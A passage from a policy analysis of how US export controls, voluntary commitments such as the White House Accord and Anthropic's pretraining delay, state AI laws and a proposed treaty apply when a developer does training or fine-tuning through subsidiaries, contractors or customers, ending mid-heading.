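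In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that this requirement still applied, even though it had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of chip controls from January 2025. Some sellers seem to have thought that the requirement had lapsed with the Diffusion Rule, but Crowell & Moring (2026) explain that the requirement was older. Quartz (2026) links the guidance to questions about whether Chinese AI companies had been able to acquire chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

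Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips that they could not buy. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Data centres in Southeast Asia bought the chips and sold time on them to customers in China.

Since November 19, 2026, a rule on remote access has required suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent. The rule also covers Macau and the embargoed countries. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or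 334 of its newer B200s, would exceed the limit.

#### Provisions aimed at corporate structure

The limit applies to the total a data centre provides to all such customers, so TuneCo and a sister company could not get around it by each renting half the chips. Data centres that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole" count as one.

Suppliers also have to collect the results of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in China or the other covered countries owns or controls them. According to the preamble, this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If a data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first.

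The rule still applies when a data centre takes on Chinese-owned customers after its chips arrive. The operator then needs its own authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to obtain a licence.

Unlike the 50% rule, this rule also covers computing power provided "for" a restricted company through an intermediary. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), it applies when someone uses the chips to train or supply models that go to such a company. If ParentCo hired an independent firm in Malaysia to fine-tune a model, the work could count toward the limit even though ParentCo owned no shares in the firm.

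Ownership can also bring lighter treatment. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use, but exempts recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the supplier reports the sales to BIS each month. If ParentCo were American, TuneCo could receive chips in Singapore without the licence that an independent local company would need.

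#### How much fine-tuning fits below the limit

The limit is low for training a frontier model but fairly generous for fine-tuning one. An H100 counts as 15,832 units, or about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Chips totaling 12 million units could therefore perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^17 if training keeps them 40% busy, a plausible rate.

| Training run | Time needed at the limit |
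|---|---|
| ParentCo's original training, case A (2 × 10^26) | about 21 years |
| TuneCo's fine-tuning, case B (2 × 10^25) | about 2 years |
| TuneCo's fine-tuning, case A (6 × 10^24) | about 230 days |

Smaller projects fit easily within the limit. For example, the 512 chips that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would be below it if each counted for no more than an H100. A restricted company that already has a good base model, perhaps one that anyone can download, could rent enough computing power abroad to improve it considerably.

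ParentCo's group could also divide its work between unconnected data centres. The limit applies to each data centre and those linked to it, not to each customer, so the group might rent 700 H100s in Malaysia for one project and 700 from an unrelated operator in Thailand for another. Combining them for a single run would be slower and might count as linking the two data centres.

National Law Review points out that the rule also does not apply to chips in American data centres, because they have not been exported. TuneCo could therefore rent as many as it liked in Texas.

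#### Doubts about BIS's authority

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given the agency authority over cloud computing services, but Congress has not passed it.

BIS now claims that a 2023 control already imposed part of the restriction, by requiring a licence if a Chinese-headquartered company is a data centre's main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. It tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. This reading is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice about computing capacity. The Federal Reserve had a similar problem in *Dimension Financial*, where the Supreme Court cited its earlier statements on nonbank banks against it. A data centre operator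 challenging the remote access rule could cite both the earlier advice and the unpassed bill, though BIS can answer that its rule regulates chips, which the export laws clearly cover.

### Why the sales to Singapore subsidiaries were lawful

In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they were supplying AI models to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms that the US government believes have ties to China's military. The OECD's AI incident database entry *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2026) describes the sales as legal under US rules at the time.

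The 1260H list mainly restricts the Defense Department's own purchases. It does not make selling to a listed company illegal, although the Atlantic Council notes that many people treat the list as a sign of which Chinese companies Washington considers a threat. Export law could have restricted the sales separately, but it did not extend restrictions on a parent company to its subsidiaries' purchases of AI services.

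The 50% rule would not have changed this even if it had been in force, because it extends the Entity List, the military end-user list and some Treasury sanctions, but not the 1260H list. The ultimate-parent test would have covered all three subsidiaries, but it applied to chips, not to answers from a model that runs on someone else's chips. The Diffusion Rule included a control on exporting model weights, which BIS never enforced and has now repealed. That control would also have been poorly suited to this case, because customers who query a model over the internet never receive its weights.

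The remote access rule may have made some of these sales harder. On Jones Day's reading, an operator may need a licence if its data centre in Singapore runs an American model for Chinese-owned customers and devotes more than 12 million units of computing power to them. The rule would not cover the same sale from a data centre in the United States. Whether Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary can lawfully use a model could therefore depend on where the chips are, which the subsidiary may not know. The rule is only weeks old, and it is not clear that BIS intends this result.

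The Atlantic Council writes that after the Commerce Department lifted its brief restrictions on Anthropic's models, the government went back to letting each AI company decide which customers were safe.

### The policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies set different limits on access. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong, under policies that forbid distillation. OpenAI blocks access from China and Hong Kong but accepts some Chinese-owned customers in places where it believes it can enforce its protections. Anthropic limits access from China and Hong Kong and also considers who owns the customer. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* reports that about a month before BIS issued the 50% rule, Anthropic decided to cut ties with companies more than 50% owned by a parent company in China.

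A Singapore company wholly owned by Alibaba could therefore be a customer of Google and possibly of OpenAI, but not of Anthropic. Anthropic's test is closer to the ultimate-parent test for chips than to the 50% rule, because it depends on where the owner is located and not on whether the US government has listed that owner.

A company can adopt such a policy quickly, without waiting for Congress. But the policy binds only that company, so a customer that Anthropic turns away can go to a competitor. A company that refuses Chinese-owned customers also loses revenue, which may go to its competitors.

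#### Distillation and the accusation against Alibaba

All three companies worry that customers will use their models to train competing ones. OpenAI said it had suspended access to its API, which software developers use to connect to its models, for Alibaba-affiliated users in June 2026 because it suspected distillation. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*, OpenAI disclosed the suspension after the Financial Times contacted it.

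Anthropic made a more detailed accusation the same month. In a letter to the Senate banking committee, it alleged that Alibaba had distilled Anthropic's Claude model through nearly 29 million exchanges on about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 1,160 exchanges per account, few enough that a single account might not stand out. The total is about 36 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models, although an exchange is not necessarily a useful training example.

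The Atlantic Council cites no response from Alibaba, and no public response is known. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with Alibaba and has supported tighter controls on China, but it is the only company with full records of the accounts.

An ownership test would have done little about the conduct that Anthropic describes, because it works only when a customer identifies itself truthfully or the seller can discover who owns the customer. Someone who opens 25,000 accounts under false names would also conceal a Chinese parent company. The test is more useful against distillation by a subsidiary that signs up openly, and the Atlantic Council cites reports that Anthropic has also acted against distillation through Singapore-based subsidiaries.

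In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House treated the distillation of American models as a national security concern. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, after speculation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had used American companies' technology to train its Kimi K3 model.

### What happens at 51%, 49% and 30% twice

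Suppose ParentCo is headquartered in China and is on the Entity List, and TuneCo is in Singapore. Suppose also that the 50% rule is in force, that any other restricted owner is also Chinese and listed, and that all remaining shareholders are unrestricted. The table shows how three tests would treat TuneCo as ParentCo's stake changes.

| Who owns TuneCo | BIS's 50% rule | Anthropic's cut-off, as Axios describes it | Ultimate-parent test for chips |
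|---|---|---|---|
| ParentCo, 51% | Restricted | Refused | Licence needed |
| ParentCo, exactly 50% | Restricted | Not refused | Uncertain |
| ParentCo, 49% | Not restricted, but a warning sign | Not refused | Uncertain |
| ParentCo and another restricted company, 30% each | Restricted | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| ParentCo has no shares but controls TuneCo by contract | Not restricted, but a warning sign | Not refused | Probably no licence needed |

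The difference between "50 percent or more" and "more than 50%" matters for joint ventures, which two partners often own equally. If ParentCo owned exactly half of a joint venture, BIS would restrict the venture, but Anthropic's ownership threshold would not exclude it.

ParentCo could cut its stake in TuneCo from 51% to 49% by selling 2% of the shares to a friendly investor. It might still choose TuneCo's managers and receive nearly half of the profits. BIS partly anticipated this by treating a significant minority stake, or shared directors, as a "red flag" that requires the seller to investigate further. But a red flag does not restrict TuneCo itself, and the seller can make the sale if it finds no sign that the goods will go to ParentCo.

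Under the 50% rule, the stakes of all restricted owners are added together, even if the owners are not working together, so two owners with 30% each count as 60%. In BIS's example, one listed company holds 35% and another holds 15%, which just meets the threshold. Axios refers to "a parent company", which leaves it unclear whether Anthropic adds stakes in the same way. The ultimate-parent test is also harder to apply in such cases, because a company with two 30% shareholders may not have a parent.

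#### Chains of companies

The 50% rule applies separately at each level of ownership. If ParentCo owns half of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of TuneCo, then the holding company and TuneCo are both restricted, although ParentCo's economic interest in TuneCo is only 25%. Adding another half-owned company to the chain would reduce that interest to 12.5%, but the company at the end would still be restricted.

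The same method can also miss a much larger interest. Suppose ParentCo owns 49% of TuneCo directly and 49% of a holding company that owns the other 51% of TuneCo. ParentCo owns less than half of the holding company, so the holding company is not restricted and its shares in TuneCo do not count. Under the rule, the restricted stake is 49%, but ParentCo's economic interest is 49% plus 49% of 51%, or about 74%. A seller would have good reason to treat this structure as a red flag, but TuneCo would not be restricted automatically.

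The restrictions also pass only from owners to the companies they own. An unlisted investor that owned ParentCo could set up TuneCo as ParentCo's sister company instead of its subsidiary. The 50% rule would then not apply, because ParentCo would own no shares in TuneCo. The rule also does not cover companies in the United States, whoever owns them, because a sale within the country is not an export. If TuneCo were an American company, it could buy chips, but it would still need a licence to send them to ParentCo.

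#### Control without shares

ParentCo might own no stake in TuneCo but pay for its staff, supply its base model and have exclusive rights to everything it produces. The 50% rule does not cover this arrangement because it tests only for ownership, whereas American banking law also tests for control.

The remote access rule comes closer to a control test, since the required checks cover "ownership or control". But National Law Review's account suggests that control matters only for the checks, and that the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Jones Day describes the licence requirement as also covering companies that Chinese owners control. If National Law Review is right, a data centre operator could discover that ParentCo controlled TuneCo by contract and still not need a licence to serve TuneCo, unless TuneCo was using the chips for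 ParentCo.

A law on AI developers that defined affiliates by majority ownership would have the same gap. A fixed percentage is attractive because companies and regulators can tell from a share register whether a company is an affiliate.

### The cost of checking who owns a customer

A seller can easily check who owns a customer only if it can get the customer's share register. Before the 50% rule, an exporter could check its customers against the government's published list of restricted names. The rule also restricts some companies that aren't on the list, so the exporter has to investigate the owners of its unlisted customers. BIS admits that this will take more time and money, particularly if a listed company is privately held and publishes little about its structure.

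Thea Kendler, a former Commerce official responsible for export administration, told Axios that the rule would require more investigation even from companies that are outside sensitive industries and do no business with China. She doubted that small and medium-sized companies could manage it. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist for technology companies, argued that American firms might lose ground to foreign competitors while the American firms searched for ownership records.

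BIS replies that exporters should already be checking ownership, because the Treasury's sanctions use the same test. This is a fair point about large exporters and banks, but it is less convincing for a small manufacturer that has never had a customer with links to a sanctioned party. BIS estimated that extending the Entity List and the military end-user list would bring in only about 205 more licence applications and 35 more appeals a year. But those figures measure the government's extra work, and most of the cost to business comes from checking customers whose orders turn out not to need a licence.

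Kit Conklin, a former adviser to the House committee on China who now works for the risk-management company Exiger, defended the rule as a way to restrict some of the worst violators of export law automatically and said it gives companies clarity. Under the old standard, an exporter could sell to Shanghai Biren's new subsidiary and then find that BIS disapproved. With a 50% test, the exporter can tell in advance whether the subsidiary is restricted. BIS also doesn't have to find and list each new subsidiary, a process that a listed company could stay ahead of by registering another one.

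Google or OpenAI could reasonably investigate who owns a corporate client that spends millions of dollars a year, and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would not be hard to identify. Checking the owners of every small account would cost far more and drive away ordinary users. But a check limited to large customers would miss accounts like those in Anthropic's allegation, each of which was apparently small.

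### The comparison with spyware vendors

The Atlantic Council argues that AI companies and governments are repeating a mistake from the regulation of spyware, software that secretly monitors someone's phone or computer. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and related technology, added spyware to the items they control. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the agreement loosely, so vendors could move to wherever the controls were weakest. The think tank's Mythical Beasts project, which mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid restrictions in any one of them. Investors also moved money across borders, which made it hard to trace who ultimately owned a vendor.

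The comparison with spyware companies supports checking companies' owners instead of their names, since a new company costs little to register. But the spyware companies were sellers trying to escape controls on their own exports, while Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were buyers. An ownership test for customers would not have stopped the Israeli vendor QuaDream from selling through its foreign subsidiary. The closer parallel in AI would be a developer that moved its fine-tuning abroad to avoid rules at home.

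The Atlantic Council recommends that governments regulate the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, and suggests starting by expanding the 50% rule. It would require AI resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners. It also wants export policy to follow individuals, because the founders and staff of spyware companies often reappear at new firms after the old ones attract attention. Following individuals would help with some of the cases that a 50% test misses. If ParentCo sold its shares in TuneCo but the same executives ran both companies, a seller could find the connection by checking the executives but not by checking the shareholders. Zhipu and its new subsidiary, for example, shared leaders. But executives also change jobs for ordinary reasons, and a rule that restricted every company that hired a former ParentCo executive would affect many firms with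 no other link to ParentCo.

Its remaining proposals are to screen American investment in foreign companies that develop offensive AI capabilities and to persuade allies to adopt similar controls. Cooperation would matter most if Chinese companies could get comparable models elsewhere, because US restrictions would then make Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lose customers without keeping the technology from anyone.

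## Voluntary commitments and pauses that bind the company that signs

Unlike a law, a voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it. In this section, ParentCo is again an American developer, and TuneCo is its fine-tuning subsidiary. If ParentCo promises to audit its models or delay a training run, the promise applies to TuneCo only if it includes the companies ParentCo controls.

### The White House Accord and its signatories

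On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment
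- give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess it
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

As quoted in press reports, the Accord does not mention subsidiaries, affiliates or contractors. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes an opening reference to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", and a commitment by each signatory to monitor "its models". TuneCo fits the opening words well, because it trains the model further and deploys it, but TuneCo did not sign. If ParentCo had signed, it could argue that the released version was TuneCo's model, not its own. Most readers would probably reject that argument for a wholly owned company, but the quoted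 text does not rule it out.

Some large companies are also missing from the accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which includes some independent testing, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not.

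A model can therefore lose a safeguard when it passes to another company. If a company that signed the Accord licensed its model to one that did not, and the second company fine-tuned and sold it, it would be unclear whether either had promised to have the final version audited.

### The deadlines of December 2026 and January 2027

The Accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House published a set that it had agreed with the six companies, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

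| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

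These are mostly deadlines for setting up a system of oversight. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. ParentCo could meet all five deadlines before anyone had decided whether its auditor may examine TuneCo's models. The auditor's contract would probably have to specify this, since an auditor needs to know whose records it can see.

### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

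The September reports name xAI as a party to the Accord, while the December statement names SpaceX. xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, and SpaceX has also bought the coding tool Cursor.

It matters which company a commitment names. A promise by xAI would cover xAI and perhaps any companies it controls. If SpaceX held Cursor separately, Cursor would be xAI's sister company, and xAI would have no obvious power to make promises for it. A promise by SpaceX, which controls both, could more easily cover models that either of them trains. There is no sign that SpaceX has avoided any commitment. The December statement names SpaceX, and Elon Musk, who signed in September, runs the company.

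Which company signs also affects the board committee. A parent normally picks the directors of a company it wholly owns, so a committee of TuneCo's board would have little independence from ParentCo. A committee of ParentCo's board could oversee both companies if it received reports about TuneCo. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, so it raises the same question of which board should appoint its committee.

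### Whether anyone could enforce the Accord

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could still punish companies that break their public promises.

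An FTC deception case might suit the subsidiary problem, because the FTC asks how reasonable customers would understand a statement, and few customers study corporate structure. If ParentCo advertised that outsiders audit its models, and TuneCo advertised a product built on ParentCo's model, customers might well believe that someone had audited the product. The case would be much weaker if TuneCo used its own brand and never mentioned ParentCo. ParentCo could also protect itself by stating clearly that its promise did not cover TuneCo, since the FTC would be penalising only a misleading statement.

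### Anthropic's delay and the research that continues

Anthropic has gone further than the Accord by promising to hold back some of its own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a law on frontier AI and describes several voluntary first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time".

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and to improve alignment, according to the passage on the delay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The passage does not attribute the decision to any particular incident. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied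 with its progress by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

Other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time post-training them.

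If Anthropic did that, it would still be keeping its promise, because the promise concerns pretraining. A developer that makes the same promise can go on fine-tuning its existing models itself. It would need a subsidiary for this only if it had also promised to stop post-training.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins. But the post reports that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That is fairly good evidence that the company did postpone something.

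### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's second promise is that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes the commitment and calls it hopelessly inadequate. Tech Trenches reports that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic therefore has to decide which research counts as safety work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

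The wait does not stop capabilities research, because researchers can keep using the previous model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock use the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much waits would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimate a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day wait. These delays are longer than a single wait because the lost time accumulates over successive models. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but they give a rough idea of what a developer would gain by getting around each commitment. A developer would have much more reason to create a company to avoid a 60-day wait that set progress back four months than to avoid one that set it back two or three days, which would hardly be worth the effort.

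### Work by an affiliate, a contractor or a customer

Suppose ParentCo made both of Anthropic's promises in the same words. The sentence on the 14-day wait refers to what "we" will not do and does not mention affiliates, contractors or customers. The pretraining promise refers to "our next model".

| Who does the work | Delay to pretraining | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| ParentCo | Covers a new base model, but not fine-tuning | Covered |
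| TuneCo | Arguably covers a base model made for ParentCo, but not fine-tuning | Uncertain |
| Contractor working for ParentCo | Probably covers a base model made for ParentCo, but not fine-tuning | Probably covered |
| Independent customer | Not covered | Not covered |

The contractor is easier to classify than the subsidiary. If ParentCo paid an outside firm to run experiments with the new model, ParentCo would be using the model through that firm. TuneCo, as a subsidiary, might choose its own experiments and keep the results, at least on paper. Companies usually define "we" in a prospectus to include their subsidiaries, but there is no such convention for a chief executive's essay. ParentCo could remove the doubt by promising that nobody would use the model for capabilities research during the wait.

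A customer could use the new model only if it had access within the 14 days. Anthropic's pause on general releases makes such early access less likely for now. Without a pause, ParentCo could sell access on the first day, and a customer could immediately start using the model to improve its own models. If TuneCo signed up as an ordinary customer, ParentCo could argue that it was treating its subsidiary like any other.

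It may also be unclear when the 14 days begin. Suppose ParentCo finishes pretraining on March 1 and TuneCo fine-tunes the model until May 1. If ParentCo treats March 1 as the end of training, the wait is over by mid-March, before the finished version exists. TuneCo's version might need its own wait, but only if it also "advances the frontier". A corporate group could avoid this second wait by releasing a series of small improvements and treating each as too minor to count. When Lifland models a longer waiting period, he assumes it applies to every incremental improvement, an assumption he describes as generous.

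Amodei's proposed legislation would handle TuneCo better than the voluntary promise does. As Häggström quotes the proposal, a much more capable frontier model "cannot be used" to improve future ones for a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. That wording applies no matter who uses the model. But Diario TI reports that the law would apply only to frontier companies, so its drafters would need either to count TuneCo as a frontier company or to forbid ParentCo from letting anyone else use the model to improve future ones.

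### The reach of company safety frameworks

Several developers also publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describe the tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, and complains that this amounts to one document for the law and another "for real".

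California can penalise ParentCo for breaking its statutory framework, but not simply for departing from a voluntary policy. ParentCo could promise in the voluntary policy to test TuneCo's models, but leave those models out of the statutory framework. If it then broke the promise, the state would have to rely on the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Which models a framework covers depends on how the developer describes them. If ParentCo's framework applied to "models we develop", it would leave the same doubt about whether TuneCo is covered as the Accord does. Adding "or our affiliates" would cover TuneCo, but not an independent company that fine-tuned the model under contract. A promise to test every model built on ParentCo's weights would cover both. ParentCo could keep that promise by writing testing requirements into its licences, unless it had published the weights.

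### A proposed international limit on training by anyone

A different approach is to limit training itself, regardless of who has signed a promise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, contains a draft treaty led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23.

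Both companies would far exceed these limits. ParentCo's original training uses 200 times the permitted amount in case A and 90 times in case B. TuneCo's fine-tuning uses 60 times the post-training limit in case A and 200 times in case B. A government that joined the treaty would have to stop the work whether ParentCo, TuneCo or an unrelated contractor was doing it, so nobody would need to examine share registers or ask why ParentCo had created a subsidiary.

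The post-training limit is also low enough to affect reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. If DeepSeek's chips had the speed of an H100 and were busy 40% of the time, that training used about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, slightly above the limit. If they were busy only 25% of the time, the total was slightly below the limit.

Such a low limit would be hard to enforce. A hundred H100s, busy 40% of the time, would reach 10^23 operations in about a month, so inspectors would have to find groups of chips that small and establish what they were running. The MIRI team proposes tracking AI chips and verifying how their owners use them. Governments that distrust each other would have to accept this monitoring inside their own data centres, which is much more demanding than asking one company to open its records.

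The treaty would also bind only the countries that joined it. ParentCo could try to move TuneCo's work to a non-member country, much as spyware vendors moved to places with weaker export controls. Chip tracking would make this harder if it also covered exports to non-members.

Lifland favours pausing AI research and development and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic's voluntary measures fit that view, since they slow parts of its work without requiring any other company or country to slow down.

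## The drafting and enforcement options compared

The table shows who, if anyone, would owe duties for the version of the model that TuneCo releases. In case A, ParentCo's training alone exceeds 10^26 operations. In case B, only the two companies' combined training does. The last three rows assume that ParentCo is on the Entity List, has signed the White House Accord, or operates in a country that has joined the treaty.

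| Regime | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 15% counting rule | Unclear, because the rule does not settle which company is responsible | Someone, if the regulator may add the companies' operations together |
| $1 billion spending trigger | Nobody, if the group splits its spending | Same |
| SB 1047, final text | Probably nobody, because of the $10 million condition | Nobody, unless the companies acted in concert |
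| RAISE Act, March 2025 | Arguably ParentCo | Nobody, unless the companies acted in concert |
| SB 53 (California) | Probably nobody, unless ParentCo sells it | Probably nobody |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | As in California, unless the companies acted in concert | Probably nobody, unless the companies acted in concert |
| EU AI Act | ParentCo, if TuneCo acts on its behalf | Same |
| BIS's 50% rule, now suspended | TuneCo is restricted because of its owner | Same |
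| White House Accord | ParentCo, if "its models" includes TuneCo's | Same |
| Proposed treaty from MIRI | Both companies must stop | Same |

The rules most likely to cover TuneCo in both cases apply regardless of how much each company did. The EU's life-cycle rule depends on whom TuneCo works for, BIS's rule depends on who owns it, and the treaty applies to anyone who trains a model. The state laws are less likely to cover TuneCo because they probably count each company's computation separately, and the spending trigger has the same weakness because it counts each company's spending separately.

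The two cases also need different fixes. In case A, ParentCo already has duties, so a legislature only has to extend them to TuneCo's version. In case B there may be no duties to extend, so the legislature has to change how the law counts.

### Adding up affiliates' computation and spending

California and New York already add up affiliates' revenue. If they added up computation too, the group's total would be 2.06 × 10^26 operations in case A and 1.1 × 10^26 in case B, both above the threshold. Neither state would have to prove why ParentCo created TuneCo.

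A law that added up all the operations used by commonly controlled companies would burden companies that merely share an investor. Suppose an investment fund controls two unrelated start-ups, and each trains its own model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Each start-up would have a total of 1.2 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold, although neither model reaches it. A drafter can avoid this by adding operations together only if they went into the same model.

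Spending is harder to limit in this way because one research budget can serve many models. If the two start-ups spent $600 million each, they would together exceed a $1 billion threshold. The law could combine their spending only if they shared model weights, research staff or computing power.

The effect on minority investors depends on how the law defines control. Under the 25% test from banking law, a venture fund with a quarter of the voting shares in each of several AI developers would make them all affiliates. A 50% test would exclude the fund, but ParentCo could then avoid the rule by keeping 49% of TuneCo. Neither test covers an independent contractor. Adding up affiliates' operations also doesn't address distillation unless the law counts the teacher model.

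### Treating companies that act in concert as one

A rule on acting in concert can cover a contractor, or a company in which ParentCo owns no shares. New York's definition of "person" already includes the phrase "acting in concert", but a court might limit it to informal groups. A drafter could remove the doubt by stating that the phrase covers separately incorporated companies, and by specifying which of them must publish the safety framework.

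Such a rule can easily cover too much. A cloud provider that rents chips to ParentCo is knowingly cooperating with it, and so is a hospital that fine-tunes ParentCo's model with help from ParentCo's engineers. The law should therefore require a shared plan to develop the model and exclude ordinary sales of computing power, data and access. It would still miss an unrelated company that bought ParentCo's case B model and then did TuneCo's work on its own initiative, because the model would cross the threshold without any joint plan.

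### Duties that follow the model

A rule on derivatives works well in case A, because TuneCo's version descends from a model that the law already covers. The rule applies whoever owns TuneCo, so ParentCo gains nothing by selling its shares. But the rule fails in case B if it applies only to derivatives of covered models, because ParentCo's base model is below the threshold.

This option also burdens ordinary customers the most. Either the original developer is responsible for changes made by strangers, or thousands of small developers have duties of their own. The same problem arises with distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image model into smaller ones, and notes that OpenAI and others offer distillation tools to business customers. A rule aimed at TuneCo would also cover those customers unless it applied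 only to companies connected with the original developer.

The duties can also be lighter for derivatives. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models much as the United States certifies aircraft, would require a representative sample of the original tests to be rerun if a developer fine-tuned a model during the regulator's review. ParentCo could rerun such a sample for each version TuneCo releases, which would cost much less than a full assessment.

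#### Conditions on transfers and licences

A legislature could instead bar developers from handing over a model unless the recipient agrees to test it and report incidents. This would cover TuneCo, as well as a contractor or a company in which ParentCo holds 49%, because all of them need the model's weights or access to them. It would not cover people who download published weights. In case B, it would apply only if the conditions began at a lower threshold, such as 5 × 10^25 operations.

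Within a corporate group, the regulator must be able to enforce the licence conditions itself, since ParentCo has no reason to sue its own subsidiary for breaking them. The law also has to settle how much ParentCo must find out about an outside buyer. One possible standard comes from export law, where, Jones Day explains, a supplier "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Under that standard, a developer could sell to an ordinary customer without investigating every plan, but could not ignore obvious signs that the buyer meant to remove the model's safeguards.

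The burden on customers would be mostly paperwork, but a developer could use the conditions as an excuse to deny a competitor access. Standard terms written by the regulator would make that harder.

### Making the parent answer for companies it controls

A legislature could make ParentCo responsible for every duty its subsidiaries owe. The group could then no longer benefit from leaving those duties with a company that can't pay a fine. ParentCo's managers would also have a reason to supervise TuneCo's testing.

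Making ParentCo responsible for TuneCo's duties does little by itself in either case, because TuneCo probably has none. The legislature would have to make ParentCo responsible for TuneCo's models. In case B, it would also have to change the counting rule.

A vague rule on parent-company responsibility would put minority investors at the most risk. A pension fund with 10% of TuneCo and one seat on its board should not have to publish a safety framework. A conglomerate could also become responsible for a subsidiary that fine-tuned another company's model, even though the conglomerate had no part in building that model and may have no AI staff. The law can spare both by limiting the parent's responsibility to models that the group itself trained past the threshold.

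### A clause based on purpose

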